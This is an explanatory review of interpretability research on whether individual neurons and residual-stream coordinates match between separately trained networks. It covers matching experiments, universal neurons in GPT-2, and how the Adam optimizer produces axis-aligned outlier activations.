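Rotating ReLU neurons changes the function if the other weights stay the same. But the later layers might be able to adapt to the rotation, and then the original coordinates would not matter much. In 2023, Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy.

They multiplied the first layer's pre-activations (the values before the nonlinearity) by a random orthogonal matrix, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones on the same data. Then they did the same with the second layer, and so on through the network. In a network without nonlinearities, the next layer could have inverted each rotation exactly. In this network, accuracy fell substantially despite the retraining. The drop grew with depth and was similar to that from replacing the trained layers with random, untrained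 ones. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also lowered accuracy, again more in the deeper layers.

A likely reason is that ReLU discards the negative part of each coordinate. Training can arrange the neurons so that ReLU discards little useful information. After a random rotation, ReLU discards different information, which the later layers can't recover.

The experiment covers one small architecture, and a random rotation is an extreme change. The result shows that not every set of coordinates works for this network, but many different sets might still work equally well. Brown and colleagues concluded that there is no unique basis, because neurons from separate runs matched poorly.

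### Contravariance Theory

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives conditions under which two networks must agree neuron by neuron. It starts from neuroscience, where researchers compare artificial networks with brains and argue about how strict the comparison should be. The name refers to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them must be more alike.

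Layers in two networks can be weakly or strongly aligned. In weak alignment, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's pre-activations into the other's without merging distinct points. In strong alignment, the neurons correspond one to one, up to rescaling.

Their first theorem says that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one. The earlier 45-degree example shows why, if its units are now the pre-activations of ReLU neurons: z₁ and z₂ in network A, and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2 in network B. These layers are weakly aligned. At the next layer, A's values can only have kinks where z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0, and B's only where z₁ = z₂ or z₁ = −z₂. An affine map can neither move a kink nor, if it keeps different points apart, remove one. So the next layers cannot be weakly aligned if they make use of these neurons. Conversely, if both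 layers are weakly aligned, the kinks must coincide, and each neuron in A must have a partner in B with the same kink. (The partner can have the opposite sign, since ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have a kink in the same place.)

This argument only covers neurons that the network uses. For ReLU, that means some inputs fall on each side of the neuron's threshold, its outgoing weights are not all zero, and its kink is distinct from those of other neurons. The theorem guarantees that the share of matched neurons is at least

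m(ε)/d

where d is the width of the layer and m(ε) is the smallest number of used neurons in that layer with which a network of this architecture can reach a loss of ε. In this sense, a task is hard for a layer when it requires nearly all of the layer's neurons.

In a second theorem, Yamins and Nayebi assume less about the hidden layers. They assume weak alignment only at the last layer compared, and require every earlier layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no neuron is redundant. They prove that strong alignment then spreads backwards from layer to layer, except for a set of weights with measure zero.

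In transformers, they derive one-to-one agreement for MLP neurons and for attention heads, up to the invertible matrices inside each head, but they prove that the residual stream need not have any. Their Proposition 11 takes a network with stream x and builds an equivalent one with stream Rx, where R is an invertible matrix. If no coordinate of x is a linear combination of the others, a coordinate of Rx can be a rescaled copy of one in x only if the corresponding row of R has a single nonzero entry. A typical R has no such row, so none of the coordinates match even though R maps one stream exactly onto the other.

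The proposition allows any invertible R, whereas a real transformer allows fewer changes of coordinates. The conclusion still holds for RMSNorm transformers, because a typical orthogonal matrix also has no row with a single nonzero entry. The proposition shows only that the coordinates can differ. Training could still favour some of them, for instance through the Adam optimizer, which scales the step for each weight separately.

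Yamins and Nayebi use this result to explain an earlier finding by Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, who compared vision transformers and found good agreement under linear and orthogonal maps but little under permutations. Tests on residual coordinates would miss matching neurons elsewhere in the network. The theory predicts that the MLP neurons of such models match, to the extent that the task requires them.

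### How far the theory's assumptions hold

The first theorem requires weak alignment at adjacent layers, which some evidence supports. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a measurement on AlexNet-like image networks from separate runs, in which linear maps between runs worked much better on pre-activations than on activations after the nonlinearity. They interpret the drop as a sign that the networks use their neurons.

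The drop is also evidence against one-to-one matching. If each neuron's pre-activation were a positive multiple of its partner's, ReLU would preserve that relation, and a linear map would fit perfectly after the nonlinearity too. Part of the drop could come from partners with opposite signs, or from small errors, which may be larger relative to a neuron's variance once ReLU has removed most of it.

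Nobody knows how large m(ε)/d is in real networks. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high, because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. They suggest measuring the ratio by pruning neurons or retraining narrower networks. The ratio is probably low in the very wide networks that merge best after permutation. If a ResNet of ordinary width could reach the same loss as one 32 times wider, the theorem would guarantee matches for at most 1/32 of the wide network's neurons, or about 3%.

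Real networks also never agree exactly, so the theory needs versions that tolerate error. For the backward argument, the guaranteed share of neurons that match with accuracy θ is

1 − e²L₁²L₂²⋯/((1 − θ)²d)

where e is the root-mean-square error of the affine fit at the last layer, and each factor L limits how much a mismatch can grow from one layer to the one before it. With ten such factors of 2, a width of 512 and θ = 0.9, the guarantee is empty unless e² is below about 0.000005. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate the factors for any real network. Their own account of the AlexNet result suggests that the factors are large. They argue that each linear stage squeezes out directions that are specific to one run. A big difference between two runs can then nearly vanish by the next layer, and that is what a large L means.

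They also acknowledge that a set of measure zero is negligible only if training does not tend to land in it, and they have not shown that it doesn't. The full proofs cover ReLU and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. They expect the first theorem to extend easily to GELU, but the backward argument would need a new proof. Neither theorem covers gated MLPs.

Brown and colleagues found poor neuron matches between ResNet-20 runs on CIFAR-10. This suggests that ordinary training on that task violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. It does not refute the theorems, because they apply only when those conditions hold.

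## How many neurons correspond one to one between separate runs

Yamins and Nayebi's theorems hold under conditions that nobody has fully checked in a real network. Researchers measure how many neurons correspond in practice by training several networks and counting the matches between them.

### Channels in image networks

In 2015, Li and colleagues compared two of their four ImageNet networks. Each has five convolutional layers, in which a unit is a channel, meaning one filter that the layer applies at every position in the image. They correlated every channel in a layer of one network with every channel in the same layer of the other. Correlation ignores scale, which matters because the most and least active channels in a layer differed by a factor of ten to a hundred in average activation.

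They paired the channels in two ways. The strict version gives each channel its own partner and maximizes the total correlation. The looser version, which they call semi-matching, matches each channel with its best partner, even if another channel has the same one.

In the first layer, the best pairs were near-perfect copies with correlations close to 1, while the worst had correlations of about 0.3. Deeper layers matched much less well:

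| Layer | Channels | Share with no partner above 0.5 | Lowest error of a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.34 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.38 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.42 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since a partner at that level accounts for only a quarter of a channel's variance, yet most channels in the last three layers did not meet it. Using mutual information instead, which also picks up nonlinear relationships, changed little. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

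The strict and loose pairings agreed for most channels with a good partner, but where they differed, the strict partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because two networks may cover the same subspace with different numbers of units. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, a strict pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

They looked for such groups by training a linear map to predict each channel in one network from all the channels in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The last column of the table gives the lowest error at any strength of penalty, on a scale where about 0.5 means the map predicts nothing. In the first layer, a map that used 4.7 channels per prediction on average had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without a penalty. In the second layer, a map that used 2.5 channels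 on average had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. If the two networks had differed by a random rotation, each prediction would have needed nearly all the channels. Li and colleagues call the code in these layers a mix of local (one unit per feature) and "slightly distributed". However, even the best map left about two thirds of the variance in the second layer unexplained.

In the deeper layers, the maps did poorly with or without a penalty. The features there may be unique to each network, or the fitting may have failed. Fitting seems to have been at least part of the problem, because in every layer the map without a penalty had a higher error than one with a light penalty, even though it could have used the same weights.

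To find many-to-many matches, they grouped mutually correlated channels from both networks into clusters. One cluster in the second layer contained four channels from one network and three from the other, all responding to green objects. Some clusters contained channels from only one network. They concluded that separate runs share many small subspaces but divide them into units differently.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

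In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) counted matching neurons across replications of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from five different seeds in each of two sizes. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and correlated each MLP neuron in one model with every MLP neuron in the other four, regardless of layer. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 of these neurons, so comparing two models involves about 9.7 billion pairs.

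With that many candidates, a neuron's best partner will look somewhat similar even if nothing really corresponds. To measure this effect, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations in each layer of the other model by a random matrix, which roughly rotates them. They then looked for the best partner among the resulting mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models m:

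excess(i) = mean over m of [max over j of corr(i, j) − max over k of corr(i, k)]

Here j indexes the neurons of model m, and k indexes the random mixtures. If the neurons' axes were no more special than other directions, the excess would be about zero.

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they noted that no threshold is principled. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 neurons met this threshold, or about 1.3%, though the paper also gives the figure as 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

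Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small and has a share like GPT-2 medium's, so size can't be the whole explanation. These counts allow several neurons to share a partner. A strict one-to-one pairing could lower them but not raise them, because each neuron is already matched with its best partner.

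These shares are far below what Yamins and Nayebi's theory would guarantee if language models met its conditions and, as they expect, needed a moderate or high share of their neurons. (GPT-2 uses GELU, which the full proofs do not cover.)

The universal neurons tend to have large weights, and they are usually off but occasionally very active. The other neurons' inputs to the nonlinearity are mostly close to normally distributed. A sum of many small, unrelated contributions has a similar distribution, so these neurons may each respond to a mixture of many features.

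To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit, and computes how much of a neuron's variance the label explains. Neurons in the most common family each respond to one word or part of a word, and are mostly in the first two layers. Some of these respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. They found one for 18 of the 26 letters. Other neurons respond to the previous token, for instance when it contains a comma, or to the position in the text. Still others respond to grammatical features such as negation and plurals, or to topics such as medicine or places in Canada.

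Many of these neurons have near duplicates in the same model. For example, 105 neurons responded to the marker that opens a text. Very few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights, so Gurnee and colleagues think the duplicates may share a common feature but differ on rarer ones, or the model may average several noisy detectors of the same thing. Duplicates also make one-to-one pairing partly arbitrary, because any of them could be paired with any detector of the same feature in the other run.

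Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by what their output weights do. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as years, and suppression neurons lower it. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. The runs are similar in how many neurons have each role at each depth, which pairing individual neurons would not reveal.

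A few neurons have more unusual roles. One in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large output weights but hardly changes which tokens the model predicts. It mainly increases the norm of the residual stream in directions that don't affect the prediction. The final normalization then shrinks the components that do, which makes the model less confident. GPT-2 small has a similar neuron. Other neurons switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the first token, where most heads find little information.

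### Universal neurons during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured the neurons of five GPT-2 small models on 5 million tokens at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. These figures are higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%, probably in part because a neuron needed a good partner in only one other model rather than a high average over four.

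The share of neurons counted as having close partners depends more on the threshold than on the checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, 11.33% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.4, and 2.41% had one above 0.6. Saying that a small minority of neurons have close partners is therefore safer than citing any exact percentage.

Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. By the first checkpoint, their share had already reached 83% of its later value. But that checkpoint comes after 100,000 training steps, so the neurons could have formed at any time before then.

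More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers near the middle.

Nandan and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter by setting the neurons' outputs to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing all the others reportedly changed them very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small predicts almost the same text without 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The paper calls the non-universal neurons a control, so the test may have removed only some of them.

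Even with groups of equal size, the comparison would favour the universal neurons, because they tend to have larger weights and removing one usually takes away more output. A better control would be neurons with equally large outputs and no partners. Removing universal neurons had by far the largest effect in the first layer, which contains many of the single-word neurons. Later layers probably use these neurons to identify the current token.

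### Soft matching and the rotation test

Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons with fully rotated ones. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams instead rotated the axes gradually and used a score that also works for networks of different sizes.

Semi-matching can be misleading when networks differ in size, because a wide network can look similar to smaller networks that are unrelated to each other. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, no unit of X correlates with any unit of Y, and network Z has copies of all six. If we match each unit in X and Y to its best partner in Z, both X and Y match Z perfectly.

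Soft matching gives every unit a fixed amount of weight to divide among its partners. If the networks have Nₓ and N_y units, each unit in the first has 1/Nₓ to give, and each unit in the second must receive 1/N_y. With rᵢⱼ as the correlation between two units and Pᵢⱼ as the weight on that pair, the score is the largest possible value of

Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

In the example, each unit in X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The rest goes to units with no correlation, so the score is 0.5. When the two networks are the same size, the best plan is a one-to-one pairing, and the score is the average correlation of the pairs. The corresponding distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

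For the rotation test, Khosla and Williams draw a random rotation Q and apply a fraction α of it to one network's activations, using

Q^α = exp(α log Q)

where exp and log are the matrix versions of the usual functions. At α = 0 the axes are the original ones, and at α = 1 they are random. The shape of the cloud of activations never changes, so CKA and Procrustes scores stay the same throughout. If the original axes were arbitrary, the soft matching score would stay about the same too.

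The score fell steadily as α grew, in both early and late layers of convolutional networks. It fell for two ResNet-20s trained from different seeds, for a ResNet-20 and a VGG16, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Khosla and Williams present the declines as curves and conclude that the axes agree "at above-chance levels". Brown and colleagues found that neurons in separate ResNet-20 runs match poorly, but the two results are compatible because a poor match can still be better than a random one.

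However, the score can also fall after a rotation when individual units have no counterparts. Suppose every unit in both networks is the sum of one shared signal, such as the contrast of the image, and an equally strong signal unique to that unit. Every unit then has a correlation of 0.5 with every unit in the other network, so any pairing scores 0.5. After a random rotation, the shared signal enters some units positively and others negatively, and the score drops to about zero. Nobody has shown how much of the decline in real networks comes from shared signals like this.

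In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) describe a later version of the test that avoids the problem, which they credit to a 2026 study by Khosla and colleagues. The test pairs each unit in the target network with the unit in the other network that has the strongest correlation with it, positive or negative, on one set of inputs. The score is the correlation of these pairs on other inputs. In the contrast example, rotation would now raise the score, because a few of the rotated units would carry the shared signal more strongly than any original unit. The test also searches for the rotation with the highest score, which provides an upper limit for judging the original axes' score.

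Earlier work from Khosla's group, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), points out that many standard methods in neuroscience ignore what individual neurons respond to. According to de Varda and colleagues, the 2026 study found that the original axes of vision and hearing networks, and of the brain's sensory areas, match across systems reliably better than rotated ones. They also report that these axes come much closer to the best rotation than the residual stream axes of language models do.

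### The 2026 case for clean neurons

Gurnee and colleagues treat the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis.

Much of the essay is about InceptionV1, an image network with a famous example of a neuron with unrelated meanings, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reported that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames mainly on the architecture and on weak tools. With later architectural improvements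 and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right, the low match rates that Li and colleagues found in deep layers may also be partly due to the architectures of the time.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. In one test, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by 2.9%.

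inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Other critics, quoted in the news report on the essay, doubt the broader claim. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%.

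The 90% figure and the 1% to 5% figures could both be right, because they measure different things in different models. Cammarata's figure is about whether a neuron has one main function, and Gurnee and colleagues' figures are about whether another run has a neuron active on the same tokens.

### Why a clear neuron may have no partner

Two runs can divide the same subject differently. One might have a single neuron for European cities, and the other might have four neurons that each respond to a different quarter of the mentions. All five neurons have clear meanings, but if each is either on or off and rarely on, the single neuron's correlation with any of the four is only about 0.5. Splitting a feature evenly among k neurons gives a correlation of about 1/√k. The four neurons together predict the single one perfectly, just as a few channels often predicted one channel in Li and colleagues'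 first layer.

One-to-one matching can also miss a shared feature when a neuron uses its two signs for different features. Suppose a neuron's positive activations signal one feature and its negative activations signal another, and a neuron in a second run shares only the positive one. If the features are unrelated and equally strong, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.5, even though each sign of each neuron signals only one feature. With any baseline above zero, that correlation is too low for the neurons to count as universal.

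Runs may also learn different features because there are more useful features than neurons, but chance alone can't explain the whole pattern. If each run picked its features at random from a pool of equally useful ones, the pool would have to be about 80 times larger than the number of neurons to give a neuron a 1.3% chance of a partner in another run. The chance of a partner in all four other runs would then be about one in 40 million. Yet a universal neuron in GPT-2 medium usually has a good partner in all four. On average, its best correlation in the most similar model was only about 0.1 higher than in the least similar one. Training must therefore strongly favour some features, and chance could play a large role only for the rest.

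### Why a shared neuron may have several meanings

Correlation mostly reflects a neuron's frequent or strong activations. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second meaning, tornadoes. If such a second meaning accounted for 1% of a neuron's variance, and the neuron's partner in another run had a different second meaning of the same size, the two would still have a correlation of 0.99. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations, but a label that explains most of a neuron's variance can easily miss a rare meaning.

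If correlations in the data lead both runs to learn the same mixture, even the neuron's rare meanings will match. Researchers then have to examine the neuron itself, for example by checking whether the different inputs that activate it have something in common, as Cammarata did with the cats and cars.

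## Whether the coordinates of a trained residual stream are arbitrary

Few MLP neurons have close partners in other runs, but there is a reason to look for them, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinearity, and one can rotate the whole stream of an RMSNorm transformer without changing the function the model computes. If training were equally likely to produce any of these rotated copies, a single coordinate would mean no more than a random direction, and pairing the coordinates of two runs would be pointless.

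Trained models don't fit the prediction that the coordinates are arbitrary. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers have extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate's. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) pointed out that a feature with a random direction adds only about 1/√d of its strength to each of the d coordinates, so even a very strong feature shouldn't stand out on one of them. Something in the model or its training must favour some coordinates.

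### Outlier dimensions and the kurtosis test

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each and counted any activation above 6 in absolute value as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions had outliers.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d entries xᵢ of one token's activation vector, with mean μ, it is

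kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

If a stream's coordinates are arbitrary, its entries should have a kurtosis of 3, the same as a normal distribution. One can generate a random direction by drawing d independent numbers from a normal distribution and rescaling them to length 1. If every feature has a random direction, the entries each feature adds to the stream are roughly normal. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so the entries of the whole activation vector should be roughly normal too, however strong the individual features are.

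The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, it dropped to almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the original axes.

The test has limits in both directions. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the coordinates are arbitrary, because the entries would also look normal if the features' own strengths were normally distributed. And a very high kurtosis may reflect only a few coordinates. If one coordinate holds a share s of the vector's squared length and the others look normal, the kurtosis is roughly

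s²d + 3(1 − s)²

With 1,280 dimensions and a share of 30%, this is about 117, even if the other 1,279 coordinates are completely arbitrary.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails, since it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and scales each one separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector, so it works the same way however the coordinates are rotated. The new model performed as well as the old one, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

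Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as another cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes. Keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might therefore help a model. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the weights of the trained RMSNorm model. The loss, about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error), changed by much less than it does between random seeds, so the trained model evidently did not depend on its original coordinates.

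Rounding could still matter during training, when the model computes gradients, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the first, every layer read the stream through the same rotation and wrote back through its inverse. In the second, each read and write used a different rotation. Both models reached about the same loss as the ordinary one, and in both the stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

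In the model with one shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared in the rotated activations that entered the layers, whose tails were about as heavy as those in the ordinary model. With independent rotations, the tails of these activations were small and mostly in the early layers. The outliers therefore follow the coordinates of the layers' weights rather than those of the stream, and they grow large only when many layers use the same coordinates.

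Adam, the algorithm used to train most language models, adjusts each weight separately, which could produce this pattern. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the pattern to Adam because it was the strongest remaining coordinate-dependent operation they knew of, but they allowed that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Plain gradient descent moves the weights w a small step against the gradient g, to w − ηg, where η is the step size. In coordinates rotated by an orthogonal matrix R, the weights become Rw and the gradient becomes Rg, so the next weights are

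Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

This step is the rotated copy of the step in the old coordinates. The same holds at every later step, so the run ends at a rotated copy of the same solution. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues call such an optimizer rotation-equivariant in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024). SGD is also equivariant if both runs use the same batches of data, and it remains so with momentum, which averages over past gradients.

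Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its gradient, and v, the average of its squared gradient. It changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Weights with small gradients can therefore take steps about as large as those of weights with big gradients. At the first step, once Adam has corrected for starting both averages at zero, m is g and v is g². Every weight then moves by about η, and only the sign of its gradient matters.

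Suppose there are two weights and the gradient is (2, 1). Ignoring the minus sign and the step size, Adam's first step is along (1, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the gradient is (0.71, 2.12), and Adam again steps along (1, 1), but in the new coordinates. In the original coordinates, that step is (1.41, 0). The two steps point 45 degrees apart, even though the loss and the starting point are the same. Gradient descent would step along (2, 1) in the original coordinates either way.

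Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes the difference to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry. Squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it generally gives a different result from rotating first. Reordering the entries before squaring gives the same result as reordering them afterward, and flipping their signs does not change their squares. Adam is therefore equivariant under signed permutations but not under rotations in general.

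The coordinates of a trained residual stream can be called arbitrary if training is as likely to produce any rotated copy of the network as the original. Normally distributed initial weights have the same distribution in all rotated coordinates, so this holds if the architecture and the optimizer also treat all rotations alike. Adam does not, so with Adam the argument covers only copies that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

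Singh tested the effect on attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves the attention scores unchanged. The network was a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, and it learned addition modulo 47. Singh trained pairs of copies that computed the same function at the start but had differently rotated query and key matrices. Both copies in a pair received the same data in the same order. As a control for rounding errors, other pairs differed only by a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷.

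With Adam, the rotated copies diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as the control pair did. By the end of training, the matrices W_QᵀW_K, which determine the attention scores and don't depend on the rotation, were 56% apart. (Two unrelated matrices of equal norm would be about 141% apart.) With SGD, the rotated copies differed no more than the control pair did. So the coordinates Adam worked in affected what the heads computed as well as which axes they used.

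Singh also trained rotated copies on text, aligned them with Procrustes and averaged their weights. For copies trained with Adam, the merged model's loss was 0.052 nats above the average of the two copies' losses, whereas merging copies trained with equivariant optimizers did not increase the loss. So two runs that start as exact rotations of each other can end up differing by more than a rotation. The networks were small, though, and the increase disappeared when the copies shared a short initial period of training.

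Adam seems to benefit from the ordinary coordinates of the weights. Maes and colleagues rotated the gradients of all the weights together, applied Adam and rotated the resulting step back. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters then trained 16% more slowly, and a small vision transformer 96% more slowly. Those rotations mix weights from different layers, whereas Elhage and colleagues rotated only what passes between the residual stream and the layers, and their models trained as well as before. So the benefit probably comes from something other than the axes of the stream.

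### Training without Adam

A 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories developed the outliers with Adam but not with SGD, as expected if Adam causes them. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD plus momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same contrast in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also built a version of Adam that still adapts its step sizes, but in random coordinates. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step from the rotated gradient, and rotates the step back.

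| Optimizer | Normalization | Attention softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One scale | Modified | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | One scale | Modified | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | One scale | Modified | 5.0 |
| SGD | One scale | Modified | 3.2 |
| Rotated Adam | One scale | Modified | 3.0 |
| Rotated Adam | LayerNorm | Modified | 188.4 |
| Rotated Adam | One scale per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 |
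| Rotated Adam | One scale | Ordinary | 323.0 |

The first five rows support the claim that Adam causes the outliers. RMSProp, which also divides by a running average of squared gradients, produces them too. The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others, so a lack of training probably doesn't explain their low kurtosis. Rotated Adam removed the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, rotated Adam and the modified softmax together reduced the average kurtosis on all tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0.

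The last three rows show that Adam can't be the only cause. Separate gains for each coordinate brought the outliers back, which makes sense because they act on individual coordinates. The effect of the ordinary softmax is harder to explain. It forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, while the modified version lets them add up to less, so under the ordinary softmax a head whose output isn't useful tends to put its weight on the first token. In a longer training run with rotated Adam and the ordinary softmax, the kurtosis was 446 on the first token and only 20 on later ones. Neither the softmax nor a single-scale normalization depends on the stream's coordinates, so it's unclear why these first-token outliers still line up with particular axes.

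Other changes to the architecture also reduce outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found outliers with every type of normalization they tried, even one with no learned parameters. Removing the normalization layers and stabilizing training by other means greatly reduced the outliers, even though the model still trained with Adam. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) also reports much smaller activations from changes to the architecture alone.

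These results mostly fit together if large activations and axis-aligned activations have different causes. Normalization and attention may make a very large component in the stream useful to a model. That alone would not favour any axis, but Adam or per-coordinate gains could then align the component with one. Addressing both causes works at a larger scale. The 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) was trained on a trillion tokens with three changes: the Muon optimizer (which Singh classes as equivariant), a single-scale RMSNorm and a learned projection of the embeddings. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models.

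### A special coordinate may have no partner

Kurtosis and the optimizer experiments compare the coordinates of one run with random directions in that same run. They don't test whether another run puts the same features on its coordinates. Suppose two runs each store four features in two coordinates:

Run A: x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₃ + z₄

Run B: x₁ = z₁ + z₃ and x₂ = z₂ + z₄

In both runs, A and B, every feature lies on a single axis, so the axes are special compared with random directions. But if the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, no coordinate of A has a correlation above 0.5 with any coordinate of B. If each coordinate held ten features and a pair shared only one, their correlation would be 0.1. Training with Adam could make features more likely to lie on axes in every run without making any particular grouping more likely.

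The outlier dimensions may not help match coordinates between networks. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are extreme regardless of the text, and they suspect that these coordinates are a by-product of the optimizer and have no meaning of their own. A large constant value on a coordinate raises kurtosis but doesn't affect correlation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean over the inputs.

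Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, compared two 12-layer language models trained from different seeds with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Oskin aligned the models by their read-outs, the directions in the stream that determine the predicted tokens. The aligned read-outs matched fairly well (R² = 0.81), but the directions that the two models used for the same concepts were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, about as far apart as random directions. Within a single model, the same measurement gave about 20 degrees.

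If Adam had put the same features on the same coordinates in both runs, a single signed permutation would have aligned both the read-outs and the concepts. The result is evidence against that, but it is not conclusive because it comes from one pair of models. Oskin also finds that concepts lie mostly in directions the read-out hardly uses, so an alignment fitted to the read-outs may not determine those directions.

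In another experiment, Oskin drew a random set of axes before training and added a penalty for correlations between the stream's coordinates along those axes. These models also had a fixed rotation halfway through the network and a penalty that kept concepts away from the read-out. Seven of eight runs trained successfully and adopted the chosen axes in the first half of the network. Their scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range, and their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. Any tendency of ordinary training to favor the standard axes can therefore be overridden with little loss in performance.

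### How well stream coordinates match across language models

In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues measured how well coordinates match across 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They recorded each model's residual stream on 627 sentences and averaged each coordinate over the tokens of a sentence. They left out the first token because its activations were often orders of magnitude larger than those of other tokens and inflated the results.

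De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with every other model using the best-match score from the gradual rotation test. They scored the pairs on new sentences, rotating each model of a pair in turn and averaging the results.

The average score was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap of 0.021 was small but positive in all 12 comparisons, and the score fell steadily as the rotation increased. The coordinates are therefore not arbitrary, either within a run or across runs.

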